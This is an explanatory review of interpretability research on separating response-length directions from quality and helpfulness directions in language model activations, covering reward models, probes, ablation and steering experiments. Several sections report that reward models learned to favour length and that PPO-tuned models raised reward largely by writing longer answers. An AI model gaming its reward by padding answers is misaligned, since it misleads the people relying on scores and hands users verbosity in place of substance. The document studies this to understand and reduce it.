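# Telling length directions from quality and helpfulness directions in language model activations

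## Length, judged quality and directions in activations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers have found that some properties of the text correspond to directions in the space these lists form. The length of a response is one such property, and its quality, as people judge it, may be another. These two directions are hard to tell apart because people comparing two answers to the same question tend to prefer the longer one. A direction that seems to encode helpfulness may therefore partly encode length, and vice versa. As a result, adjusting a model's activations to remove needless length could make its answers worse, and adjusting them to make it more helpful could make its answers longer.

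### How preferences become a score

Preference data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the response that an annotator preferred. *Lecture 2* of Nathan Lambert's course on reinforcement learning from human feedback gives a pair on why the sky is blue. One response explains Rayleigh scattering, while the other attributes the colour to light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator prefers the explanation, and length has little to do with it (23 words against 19). In a pair from *Lecture 8*, one answer is the single word "Paris", while the other adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers the longer answer, but the label doesn't show whether the reason was the extra facts or the extra length.

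A reward model is a model that developers train on many such pairs to give a finished response a single score. The usual training method assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response $y_c$ to response $y_r$, given prompt $x$, depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

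This is the 1952 Bradley–Terry model. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the data. The formula has no separate term for length or quality, so any feature of the text that helps predict the label will lower the loss. Lambert points out that the resulting score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length in one number.

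The most common kind of reward model is a language model with one linear layer on top. The layer takes the activation $h$ at the last token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes the reward $r = w^\top h + b$, where $w$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ is a constant.

In preference tuning, developers then train a generating model, the one that writes answers, to earn high scores. The objective is

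$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the second term charges a price for drifting away from the start. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm for this. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves.

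### Directions and how researchers use them

The activations that matter here are mostly in the residual stream, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps one vector for each token of the text. Each layer takes in that vector through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back to the vector. The residual stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for many pieces of information to lie along different directions of the same vector.

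A direction is a unit vector $d$ in this space. Projecting an activation onto it, $d^\top h$, gives one number, which may track some property of the text. Suppose activations had only two entries, and the first tracked how many tokens an answer has and the second how correct it is. Then $(1,0)$ would be a length direction, and the activation $(4,2)$ would project to 4 on it. In a real model, single entries need not mean anything, because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole residual stream along with the matrices that interact with it would not change what the model does. Researchers therefore have to find directions from data.

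One way to find a direction is to fit a linear probe, a function $f(h) = w^\top h + b$ whose weights are chosen so that its output matches a known property over many examples. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fit one in *How Much is Left?* to predict how many tokens a model still has to write. For a response of $T$ tokens, including the end marker, the target at position $t$ is $T - t$. A four-token answer therefore has targets 4, 3, 2 and 1, then 0 at the end marker. The fitted $w$, scaled to unit length, is the direction.

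The difference of means needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations of one class of examples, averages those of another, subtracts, and scales the result:

$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}.$$

If long answers average $(3,1)$ in the two-entry example and short ones average $(1,1)$, the difference is $(2,0)$ and the direction is $(1,0)$. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) computed a length direction for reward models this way. They took correct answers to school maths problems, averaging about 171 words, had a model rewrite them more verbosely to about 477 words, and contrasted the activations at the last token. Length here means the length of the finished answer. The rewrites also increase verbosity, which is how much longer or more elaborate a response is than its question needs.

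Once there is a direction, one can take it out. Null-space projection (other names are ablating, nulling and erasing) subtracts from an activation its component along $p$:

$$h_{\mathrm{null}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

Removing the component along the length direction $p$ changes the activation $h$ from $(4,2)$ to $(0,2)$. If the reward model's linear layer, with weights $w$, acts directly on this activation, the score changes by exactly $-(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. The removal therefore lowers the score of long answers only to the extent that $w$ and $p$ overlap. It also removes any evidence for quality that lies along $p$.

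To steer a model, a researcher replaces $h$ at some layer with $h + c\,d$ while the model generates text, where $c$ sets the strength and sign. With $c = 3$ and $d = (1,0)$, the activation $(4,2)$ becomes $(7,2)$. Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, along their probe's direction. Its answers to maths word problems grew longer when they added the direction and shorter when they subtracted it.

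### How strongly length and judged quality go together

The correlation is common in preference data, though its size varies. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of conversations released by Anthropic, the preferred responses are on average only 2.87 words longer than the rejected ones, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026). In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set of answers that mostly run to one or two thousand tokens, short answers are noticeably more common among the rejected. *PIKA* (2025) used a reward model to judge five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and length correlated with score at 0.31. The longest candidate won on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. *PIKA* concludes that length does not dominate the judgement, which seems fair, but a correlation of that size is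 still enough to bias a direction computed from such data toward length.

The work that made length a central worry dates from 2023 and describes the reward models of that time. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and ran PPO in three settings, all with 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama family. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, with human labels. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, with preferences based on upvotes. RLCD has conversations with synthetic labels, in which a model wrote the worse answers after being given instructions such as to be unhelpful.

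| Singhal and colleagues | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on preference pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean output length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
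| Win rate over the untuned model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the untuned model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The first three rows are related. The data favour longer answers only slightly, but the reward models favour them strongly: among eight answers to the same prompt, score and length correlated at between 0.55 and 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual examples through training and found that the pairs on which a reward model grew confident were largely those where the longer answer was preferred. When the model was confidently wrong, it had mostly scored the longer answer higher. Length is an easy feature to learn, and the models learned little from most of the other pairs.

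Sorting outputs into length bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each bin shows how much of the gain from tuning came from length. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained within bins, because the model had raised its reward almost entirely by writing longer outputs. More of the gain remained on Stack, but its answers were already close to the length limit before tuning, so they had little room to grow.

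Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone, with $R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\mathrm{len}(y)/L - 1\right|$, which peaks when an answer is $L$ tokens long. The targets were 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As the last two rows show, this reward reproduced almost all of the improvement over the untuned model. They warn that the judge, a panel of language models standing in for human annotators, may itself favour length.

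That warning does not fully explain the result, though. Picking the longest of eight samples from the untuned model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those samples were longer than the outputs of the length-only training. So training for length had changed something besides length. The paper suggests that the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers. If that is right, even a reward based only on token count can improve content.

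Balancing the data did not cleanly separate length from quality either. When Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length gap, the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, where chance is 50%. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Some of the lost accuracy may come from having fewer training pairs. DPO also lengthened answers, for instance from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. A reward model for harmlessness, however, showed a correlation of about −0.3, probably because refusals are short and safe. The link between length and judged quality thus depends on which quality the annotators are judging.

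In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 model outputs with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When they plotted the scores against the logarithm of length, scores rose with length. They call the correlation strong, but the coefficients in their appendix are more modest, from 0.18 to 0.39 depending on the model. Their causal diagram treats length as a confounder tied to the features that people care about. To reduce its influence, they trained a small second model alongside the reward model to capture the length signal, then discarded the second model. This lowered the correlations but did not eliminate them; the largest fell from 0.39 to 0.30.

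Fein and colleagues found that several reward models from 2025 and 2026 have the opposite bias and penalise verbosity. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes this to developers balancing their training data by length.

### The confound runs both ways

Suppose a researcher wants a quality direction, that is, one found by contrasting responses that people judged better with responses they judged worse. Let length lie along a direction $u$ and quality along a direction $v$, and let each add to the activation in proportion to its amount. The difference of means, before scaling, is then

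$$\bar h^{\text{better}} - \bar h^{\text{worse}} = \Delta_{\text{length}}\,u + \Delta_{\text{quality}}\,v,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two classes. Unless the better answers are on average no longer than the worse ones, the result leans towards $u$. In the two-entry example, let better answers average $(3,2)$ and worse ones $(1,1)$. The direction comes out as roughly $(0.89, 0.45)$, closer to length than to correctness. A long wrong answer at $(4,0)$ projects to 3.6 on it, and a short correct answer at $(1,2)$ to only 1.8.

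A helpfulness probe that detects only length can still score fairly well on held-out pairs if length and helpfulness are correlated in those pairs too. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer achieves about half of the reward model's margin over chance (5.7 points out of 11.5), and on Stack and RLCD it achieves a little less than half.

The same algebra applies to a length direction. If someone contrasts long answers with short ones and the long ones are also better, the difference of means includes some of $v$, and a length probe can score well by detecting quality. If the long answers are exactly the better ones, the length and quality contrasts produce the same vector under different names. Removing the "length" direction then also removes some quality, and steering toward "helpfulness" also adds some length.

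### Finished answers and answers in progress

The information a length direction can encode depends on the kind of model. A reward model receives a finished answer, so at the last token the final length is already a property of the input. Intervening on the model's activations changes the score but not the text.

Partway through an answer, a generating model has an elapsed length, the tokens written so far, and a remaining length, the tokens still to come, which is not yet settled. Merzouk and colleagues could estimate the final length from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On maths word problems with Llama-3.1-8B, their probe missed by 42 tokens on average, against 59 for the best constant guess. The probe can only have picked up an expected length, because the activation at the end of the prompt does not determine which answer will be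 sampled. When they drew ten answers to the same prompt, the lengths typically differed from their median by 30 tokens or more.

This difference is easy to miss because researchers often find a direction by running finished responses through a generating model. Each position depends only on the tokens before it, so the activations match those the model would have had while writing the same text. But the average over a finished answer's last tokens describes a complete text, whereas steering applies the direction while the model is still writing. Steering also changes the text, including its length. Length can then be a mediator, a variable that the intervention changes and that in turn changes the outcome, here the judged helpfulness of the answer.

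One view is that length has its own direction, which researchers can find and remove while leaving the representation of quality intact. A second view is that length is part of quality, since longer answers usually carry more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses this extra information to explain why judges favour longer answers. A third, sceptical view is that as long as length and quality are correlated in the data, researchers cannot tell from those data whether a direction computed from them encodes length or quality.

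The disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether one can remove length from a reward model without damaging its judgements of quality. The second is whether a quality direction remains when the better and worse answers are matched in length. The third is how much of the gain in helpfulness comes from the added length when steering or ablating a direction makes answers both more helpful and longer.

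## The view that length has a direction of its own

If length has a direction of its own, researchers should be able to find it, read a length from it, and make answers longer or shorter by moving activations along it. Studies of models that generate text have done versions of all three and are the best evidence for this view. But they use "length" for several different quantities, some more closely related to quality than others.

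### Which length a direction tracks

When a model has written 40 tokens of a 100-token answer, the elapsed length is 40, the remaining length is 60 and the final length is 100. The model can in principle get the elapsed length by counting, but it can only estimate the other two. If every answer in a dataset had the same final length, subtracting the elapsed length from that constant would give the remaining length, and a probe for one would work equally well for the other. To show that a model represents remaining length, a probe therefore has to predict it better than a baseline that is given the elapsed length.

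Some tasks also have a target length in words, characters or sentences. A user may ask for a ten-word sentence, or the format may imply a limit, as with a tweet.

A token count can't measure verbosity, because a 300-token proof can be terse and a 40-token reply to a yes-or-no question can be verbose. Of these quantities, verbosity is the most closely related to quality, since most readers consider needless words a fault. Elapsed length is the least related, because an answer can reach its fortieth token whether it is good or bad.

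### Estimating the tokens still to come

Merzouk and colleagues' Completion Length Probe predicts an answer's final length from the end of the prompt, and their Remaining Count Probe predicts the remaining length at every position of the answer. Both probes use the activations of all layers, joined into one vector, and the language models stay frozen.

The main experiments cover three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B) and seven datasets. In the two synthetic datasets, Count and Countdown, the model must count up or down between 0 and a number no higher than 300, so the prompt fixes the length. The others are GSM8K (school maths word problems), MATH (competition problems), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with reasoning), OpenThoughts-1k (long reasoning) and TriviaQA (factual questions).

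The baseline always predicts the median length in the dataset. No other constant has a lower average error, so a probe that beats it must use some information about the particular answer. The table gives each probe's error as a share of the baseline's. In each cell, the first number is for the Completion Length Probe at the end of the prompt, and the second is for the Remaining Count Probe, averaged over the whole answer.

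| Merzouk and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.51 / 0.35 |
| Countdown | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.14 / 0.10 |
| GSM8K | 0.72 / 0.52 | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.88 / 0.73 |
| MATH | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.81 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.74 |
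| TriviaQA | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.69 / 0.77 | not run |

Every ratio is below 1, so the probe's error was always smaller than the baseline's. The probe can be very accurate when the prompt fixes the length. On Countdown with Llama, its error was about 5 tokens, compared with 150 for the baseline. On the natural-language datasets, its error at the end of the prompt was 0.57 to 0.88 times the baseline's. That is a real but modest signal, though some of the error comes from the randomness of sampling.

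The probe might only pick up what kind of question the prompt asks. To test this on GSM8K with Llama, Merzouk and colleagues fitted a regression on the prompt's length and words. The regression's error was 50.5 tokens, midway between the baseline's and the probe's, so these surface features recover about half of the probe's gain. The other half requires something the model has computed, but this could be a property of the problem, such as the number of steps in its solution, rather than a token count.

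A stricter test compares the Remaining Count Probe with a countdown that starts from the estimate at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for every token written. The countdown uses elapsed length but no activations from the answer itself. The probe beat it by more than one token in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, came within a token of it in two, and did worse in five. On GSM8K with Llama, the probe's error was 36.6 tokens and the countdown's was 44.0. In most cases, then, the activations in the middle of an answer carry information about its remaining length that neither the prompt-end estimate nor the elapsed length provides.

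Two further checks support this. A probe trained on shuffled targets had an error of 66.5 to 67.6 tokens, barely below the baseline's 70.2. In Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, single-layer probes had high errors in the early layers and much lower errors from the middle of the network onwards, so the information is not just a property of the current token. The signal also appears in the larger Qwen3-32B, where the Remaining Count Probe's error on GSM8K was 0.38 times the baseline's, though this result comes from a single training run.

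All these results leave out answers that hit the limit of 1,024 tokens. For Llama, this excluded less than 1% of answers on GSM8K but 31% to 37.5% on OpenThoughts-1k, so the longest answers are missing from the dataset where length varies most.

### One direction or several

A direction that represents length in general should work on datasets other than the one used to find it. Merzouk and colleagues trained the Remaining Count Probe on one dataset, tested it on another, and compared its error with the error from always guessing the second dataset's median. Probes trained on natural-language data beat the median in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on counting tasks beat it in only 2 of 28, both in transfers from Count to Countdown. Transfers from natural language to counting beat the median in 10 of 18 cases, and transfers from counting to natural language in 0 of 22.

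Merzouk and colleagues suggest that length in the counting tasks depends on a single feature of the prompt, the number, so a probe can succeed by using any direction that correlates with it. A probe trained on natural-language data has to find something that holds across many kinds of prompt. This is encouraging for the first view, but transfer is inconsistent even between natural-language datasets. With Llama, the OpenThoughts-1k probe did better than predicting the median length on MMLU-Pro (an error of 133 tokens against 172) but worse on GSM8K (108 against 70).

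However, a failed transfer does not prove that the direction of a probe's weights $w$ is wrong, because the probe's error also depends on the size of $w$ and on the constant $b$. A probe trained on long answers could rank short answers correctly by length and still overestimate every length. Comparing the rankings, or refitting only the scale and the constant, would test the direction more fairly.

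### The jump at "Wait"

Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" before going back over their work to check a possible mistake. The model then has more to write, so if the probe tracks remaining length, its estimate should rise there, which a simple countdown can't do.

Merzouk and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B's answers to GSM8K, because the larger models rarely retract on these problems. They found 55 uses of "Wait" in 45 of 1,287 answers. The estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at these points and fell by an average of 0.7 at comparable positions in other answers. It rose at 95% of the retractions, compared with 48% of the control positions. "Wait" had the largest average jump of the 7,938 token types.

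The finding is consistent with the model keeping an estimate of the remaining length and revising it as its work changes. A simpler explanation is that the probe could have learned to add tokens whenever it detects "Wait", because that word comes before long continuations in its training data. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the control positions were similar in their place in the answer and in the probe's overall error but contained other words. All 55 retractions also fall in answers where the probe does worse than usual. In one hand-picked example, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained.

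Even on the favourable reading, the estimate rises because the model is less confident in its own draft. In such cases, remaining length is correlated with the correctness of what the model has written so far, which is part of quality.

### Making answers longer and shorter

Being able to read length from activations does not show that changing the activations will change the length. In their steering test, Merzouk and colleagues took a direction from the Remaining Count Probe's weights for one layer. They added it with strength $\alpha$ at every position while Llama-3.1-8B answered the 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

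At layer 24, steering changed length smoothly. As $\alpha$ went from −8 to +8, the typical ratio of steered to unsteered length rose from 0.65 to 1.21, and mean length rose from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. The steered text remained fairly likely under the unsteered model, with negative log-likelihood per token (higher for less likely text) rising from 0.18 to at most 0.31. No more than 2.1% of answers reached the token limit.

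Results at the other layers were less consistent. Adding the direction with $\alpha = 4$ made answers shorter at layer 8, but at layer 16 it made 67% of them reach the limit. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and the range of strengths after seeing these results. They also did not steer along random directions for comparison, so some of the effect might come from disturbing the model in any direction. At layer 24, subtracting the direction shortens answers and adding it lengthens them, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Steering also does not show that the model uses this estimate without intervention.

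The experiment did not include a measure of task accuracy under steering, which is its most important omission for the view that length has its own direction. A 155-token solution could be the usual 227-token solution without its padding, or it could be missing a step. If accuracy had stayed steady across the range, the experiment would be good evidence that length can vary on its own, at least for school maths. Likelihood can't replace accuracy as a measure here, because a fluent solution can still contain a wrong sum.

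### Position in the answer

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, argue more directly that length information is partly disentangled from meaning. They studied sentence summarisation, in which a model shortens a news sentence by leaving out the less important words. Some prompts set no length, some gave the number of tokens to delete, and the most specific also gave the length of the original and the number of tokens to keep.

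Moon and colleagues saved a model's activations as it generated each token of a summary, then trained a small neural network to predict the token's position in the summary, $n$, from those activations. The predictions were most accurate when the network used the output of the second layer's attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens. In Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the predictions accounted for 94% to 99% of the variance in $n$.

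Those figures look far better than Merzouk and colleagues' results, but $n$ is elapsed length. If one summary ends after 8 tokens and another after 20, the correct prediction at the fifth token is 5 for both, so a perfect score requires no information about where either summary will end. A strong signal in an early attention layer is unsurprising, because a transformer has to track token order anyway and Llama models bring in position through attention. The network that predicts $n$ also has a non-linear hidden layer, so its accuracy does not show that position lies along a single direction.

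Moon and colleagues tested control of length in a second experiment. They first trained a separate predictor on each of the 5,120 entries of this attention output in Llama-2-13B-Chat. No entry predicted length nearly as well as the full vector. The best accounted for 38% of the variance with the most specific prompt and 11% when the prompt set no length. The researchers then multiplied the most predictive entries by factors between −10 and 10 during generation. With the most specific prompt, negative factors made summaries longer and positive ones made them shorter. With the other two prompts, positive factors did not shorten them. Scaling the least predictive entries had almost no effect, a useful control that Merzouk and colleagues' steering lacks. Scaling the most predictive entries also changed output length in translation and in writing the last sentence of a story.

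Moon and colleagues used Rouge-L to check whether the summaries kept their content. Rouge-L is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference summary. With the most specific prompt, scaling the top entries raised the score. But summaries closer in length to the reference also tend to score higher, and Moon and colleagues attribute the improvement to this. Rouge-L therefore cannot show that content stayed the same while length changed.

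Their human evaluation is more useful. Raters scored 100 summaries in each setting for conciseness and informativeness, from 1 to 5. With a factor of 10, which shortens summaries, informativeness fell from 3.70 to 3.63 in the original model and from 3.31 to 3.19 in a fine-tuned one. The losses are small, and Moon and colleagues accept that some trade-off may be inherent in summarisation.

One example shows where the trade-off comes from. The unmodified model wrote that an "Armenian midfielder" might miss a match against Russia. With a factor of −5, the model added the player's name, which is useful. With −10, it also added who had told reporters, which is mostly padding. With 5, it wrote "may miss Russia against match". Changing the same entries therefore affected information, padding and grammar. At −10, some outputs were reduced to a single letter or a string of abbreviations run together.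 "Partially disentangled" is a fair description if it emphasizes that the separation is incomplete.

Moon and colleagues also found that a model's activations can predict position even when scaling them does not control length. In Llama-3-8B, the second layer's attention output predicted position almost perfectly, explaining 97% to 98% of the variance. But scaling the top entries did not effectively control length in that model or in others that use grouped-query attention, a more efficient design in which attention heads share some of their computations. Scaling worked only after the models were fine-tuned.

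### Counting down to a target

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) looked for the mechanism that compares the current position with a target. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". For targets below 11 words, almost all the model's sentences had exactly the right length.

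They copied activations from one prompt into another to locate the target length inside the model. Suppose one prompt asks for six words and the other for ten, and the model begins both sentences with the same five words. The researchers stop the ten-word sentence there and replace the activation at the token "-word" in its prompt with the one from the six-word prompt. If "telescope", the last word of the six-word sentence, becomes a likely next word, the copied activation has changed the target. This worked from about layer 4 until layer 18, after which copying had almost no effect. Information about the target must therefore reach later tokens at around layer 18.

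At that layer, three attention heads (units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one) drew noticeably on the "-word" token. One responded most strongly early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end. Their combined output grew steadily as the sentence approached its target length, whatever that length was. Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads. The copying experiment shows that the stored target affects the model's output, but the evidence that these three heads are involved is the size of their outputs.

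The model also counts down without a stated target. Given two random strings of equal length, it predicts that a third will be just as long. Replacing the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from shorter strings made the model predict a shorter third string. The stored lengths also seem similar across tasks. When activations for requested sentence lengths, random strings and DNA sequences were compared, the best-matching lengths increased together almost linearly ($r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97).

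Dunefsky and colleagues then built difference-of-means probes from the attention output at layer 18 and ran them on ordinary text. The probes responded near the ends of DNA sequences, cells in text tables, tweets in news articles and SHA-256 hashes, which are always 64 characters long in hexadecimal. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they show the range of uses but not how common those uses are.

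This is probably the best evidence that models represent length as a separate variable. A hash has a length but no helpfulness, and its last characters are no better than its first. A signal that works for hashes, table cells and sentences is therefore unlikely to be a quality signal. But in all these cases, something outside the content sets the length. Someone who asks why the sky is blue sets no target length, and a good answer ends when it has explained enough. These experiments don't show that the same heads determine when to end such an answer.

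The results also show that the stored target lengths lie along a curve in several dimensions rather than along a single direction. The model's current positions lie along a similar curve, and the two match up where position equals target. Earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues found the same shape in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for the task of breaking lines at a fixed width. A straight line through the curve can capture the broad trend from short to long, which is enough for a linear probe. But removing that line leaves the rest of the curve in place, so length could be a distinct variable that a single null-space projection doesn't remove.

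### Requested length and reasoning length

Researchers can also find a length direction from prompts instead of finished answers. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) computed a verbosity vector from prompts with instructions such as "Provide a long answer". Adding more of the vector produced longer outputs on 50 test prompts. The paper also steered towards exact sentence counts, with statistically significant improvements in four of five cases. Since the vector comes from differences in the instructions, annotators' preference for longer answers can't affect it. But it may include other things the model associates with a request for a long answer, such as more detail or more examples.

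For models that reason at length before answering, some researchers have computed directions by contrasting long and short chains of reasoning. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the models set such directions when processing the question, before generating anything. Their claim agrees with Merzouk and colleagues' result at the end of the prompt, and raises the same doubt about whether the direction tracks length or the question's difficulty, which calls for longer reasoning.

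Sparse autoencoders can find candidate directions without a contrast chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each vector, usually called a feature, is a candidate direction, and the training needs no labels for length or quality. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one with 2,048 features on the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, produced for 500 maths problems.

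They then compared responses shorter than 1,000 tokens with responses longer than 8,000. The most active features differed between the two groups. On a two-dimensional map, the features for short responses formed a compact cluster and those for long responses formed a more scattered one. The separation was weak in early layers and clearer in the middle and late layers, where Merzouk and colleagues' single-layer probes also did well.

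The lack of labels helps less than it seems to, because the researchers still use length to sort the features. If a model spends 8,000 tokens on one problem and under 1,000 on another, the first is probably hard and the second easy. The features in the "long" cluster could therefore track difficulty, or the kinds of step that hard problems require.

Zhang and colleagues' own interventions suggest that length can change as a by-product of a behaviour, with no length feature involved. They found features for reflection, in which the model checks its earlier steps. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, adjusting these features changed the number of reflective steps from 90.5 to between 58.6 and 166.9. In the example they print, the whole response also became shorter or longer, while the final answer stayed correct.

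Another result from Zhang and colleagues supports separating length from correctness. They found features associated with confidence and learned a mixture of three of them for each problem. This raised accuracy by up to 4.66 percentage points and cut token use by 13.69%. So some of the model's reasoning was dispensable, as the first view requires, but a direction for length wouldn't necessarily find the dispensable part.

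Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, gives a reason for caution about naming features. He looked for features that become active at the end of a prompt when the prompt contains an instruction. Instructions about response length changed the set of active features, whereas instructions to include a certain word hardly did. But a feature's activity was a poor guide to its function. Two features that appeared with an instruction to write in lower case had descriptions related to audio and punctuation, yet steering with either one produced lower-case text in over 90% of cases. Steering with one of the most active features for JSON never produced valid output. A feature that appears with a length instruction may likewise affect something other than length, or have no effect.

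### From finding length to separating it

A direction can predict and even control length without being separate from quality. Suppose that an activation is $h = L\,u + Q\,v$, where $L$ is length, $Q$ is quality, $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The two directions overlap, but a probe with weights $w = (1, -0.75)$ still recovers length exactly, whatever the quality, because $w^\top u = 1$ and $w^\top v = 0$.

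Now steer with that probe. Scaled to unit length, its weights are $(0.8, -0.6)$, and

$$(0.8, -0.6) = 1.25\,u - 0.75\,v.$$

Adding this vector raises length by 1.25 and lowers quality by 0.75. The probe isolates length by pointing away from $v$, so moving an activation along it also moves the activation away from quality. Changing length alone requires adding $u$, and the probe's weights do not point along $u$ unless $u$ and $v$ are at right angles. Merzouk and colleagues steered along a probe's weights, so this could happen in their experiment, and only a measure such as accuracy would reveal it. Even a vector that changes only length inside the model would change the text, which could make it better or worse.

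The positive evidence also leaves a gap for reward models, because most of it concerns remaining length or distance to a target, which a model needs while it is writing. A reward model computes its score at the last token of a finished answer, where the remaining length is zero whether the answer has 50 tokens or 500, so a direction that tracked only remaining length would not distinguish the two. A reward model that favours long answers must be using some other trace of length, such as elapsed length or the amount of content. Whether one can remove that trace without harming the model's judgements is a separate question.

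## The view that length is part of what makes an answer good

A recipe that leaves out the oven temperature is shorter and worse than one that includes it, and the same is true of a proof that leaves out a case. Facts, steps and caveats take words, so among answers written to help, those that contain more of what the reader needs will usually be longer. If so, the length-related signal that a reward model uses may largely reflect content. Removing everything correlated with length would then remove much of what readers value, and fully separating length from quality would be the wrong goal.

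### Two causal graphs

The dispute is partly about what causes the correlation. In one causal graph, the content of an answer determines both its length and how good people judge it to be:

$$\text{length} \leftarrow \text{content} \rightarrow \text{judged quality}.$$

In the other, length sways the judge directly, whatever the words contain:

$$\text{length} \rightarrow \text{judged quality}.$$

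Suppose an answer has $C$ words of useful content and $P$ words of padding, so its length is $L = C + P$. The judge's score depends on $C$ in the content graph and on $L$ in the direct graph. If $C$ and $P$ vary independently across answers, the covariance between $C$ and $L$ equals the variance of $C$, so longer answers get higher scores on average under both graphs. However, adding padding raises the score in the direct graph and leaves it unchanged in the content graph.

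The graphs also have different implications for a quality direction. If content drives both length and quality, better answers contain more content, and the direction encodes that content along with any separate token count the model keeps. Its correlation with length is then not a defect, and removing the correlated part would damage the direction. If only length affects the judge's verdict, what was labeled a quality direction is a length direction, and steering a model along it would make its answers longer but no more useful.

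Both effects can be present at once, and the graph can differ between judges. Even if annotators care only about content, a reward model trained on their labels may learn to score length, because length is easier to detect. The content graph would then describe the annotators, and the direct graph would describe the reward model.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues tried to separate the two influences experimentally. They assume that the quality of a response $z$ to an instruction $x$, as an evaluator $e$ perceives it, has two parts:

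$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x).$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that the evaluator accepts the response. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition does not depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the response, measured as conditional entropy. Repeating a text does not increase $H$, but in GPT-4's ordinary answers $H$ rose with the word count.

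Hu and colleagues varied each part by giving GPT-4 different instructions. A second copy of GPT-4 then compared these answers with GPT-4's ordinary answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests. A win rate of 50% means the new answers did as well as the ordinary ones.

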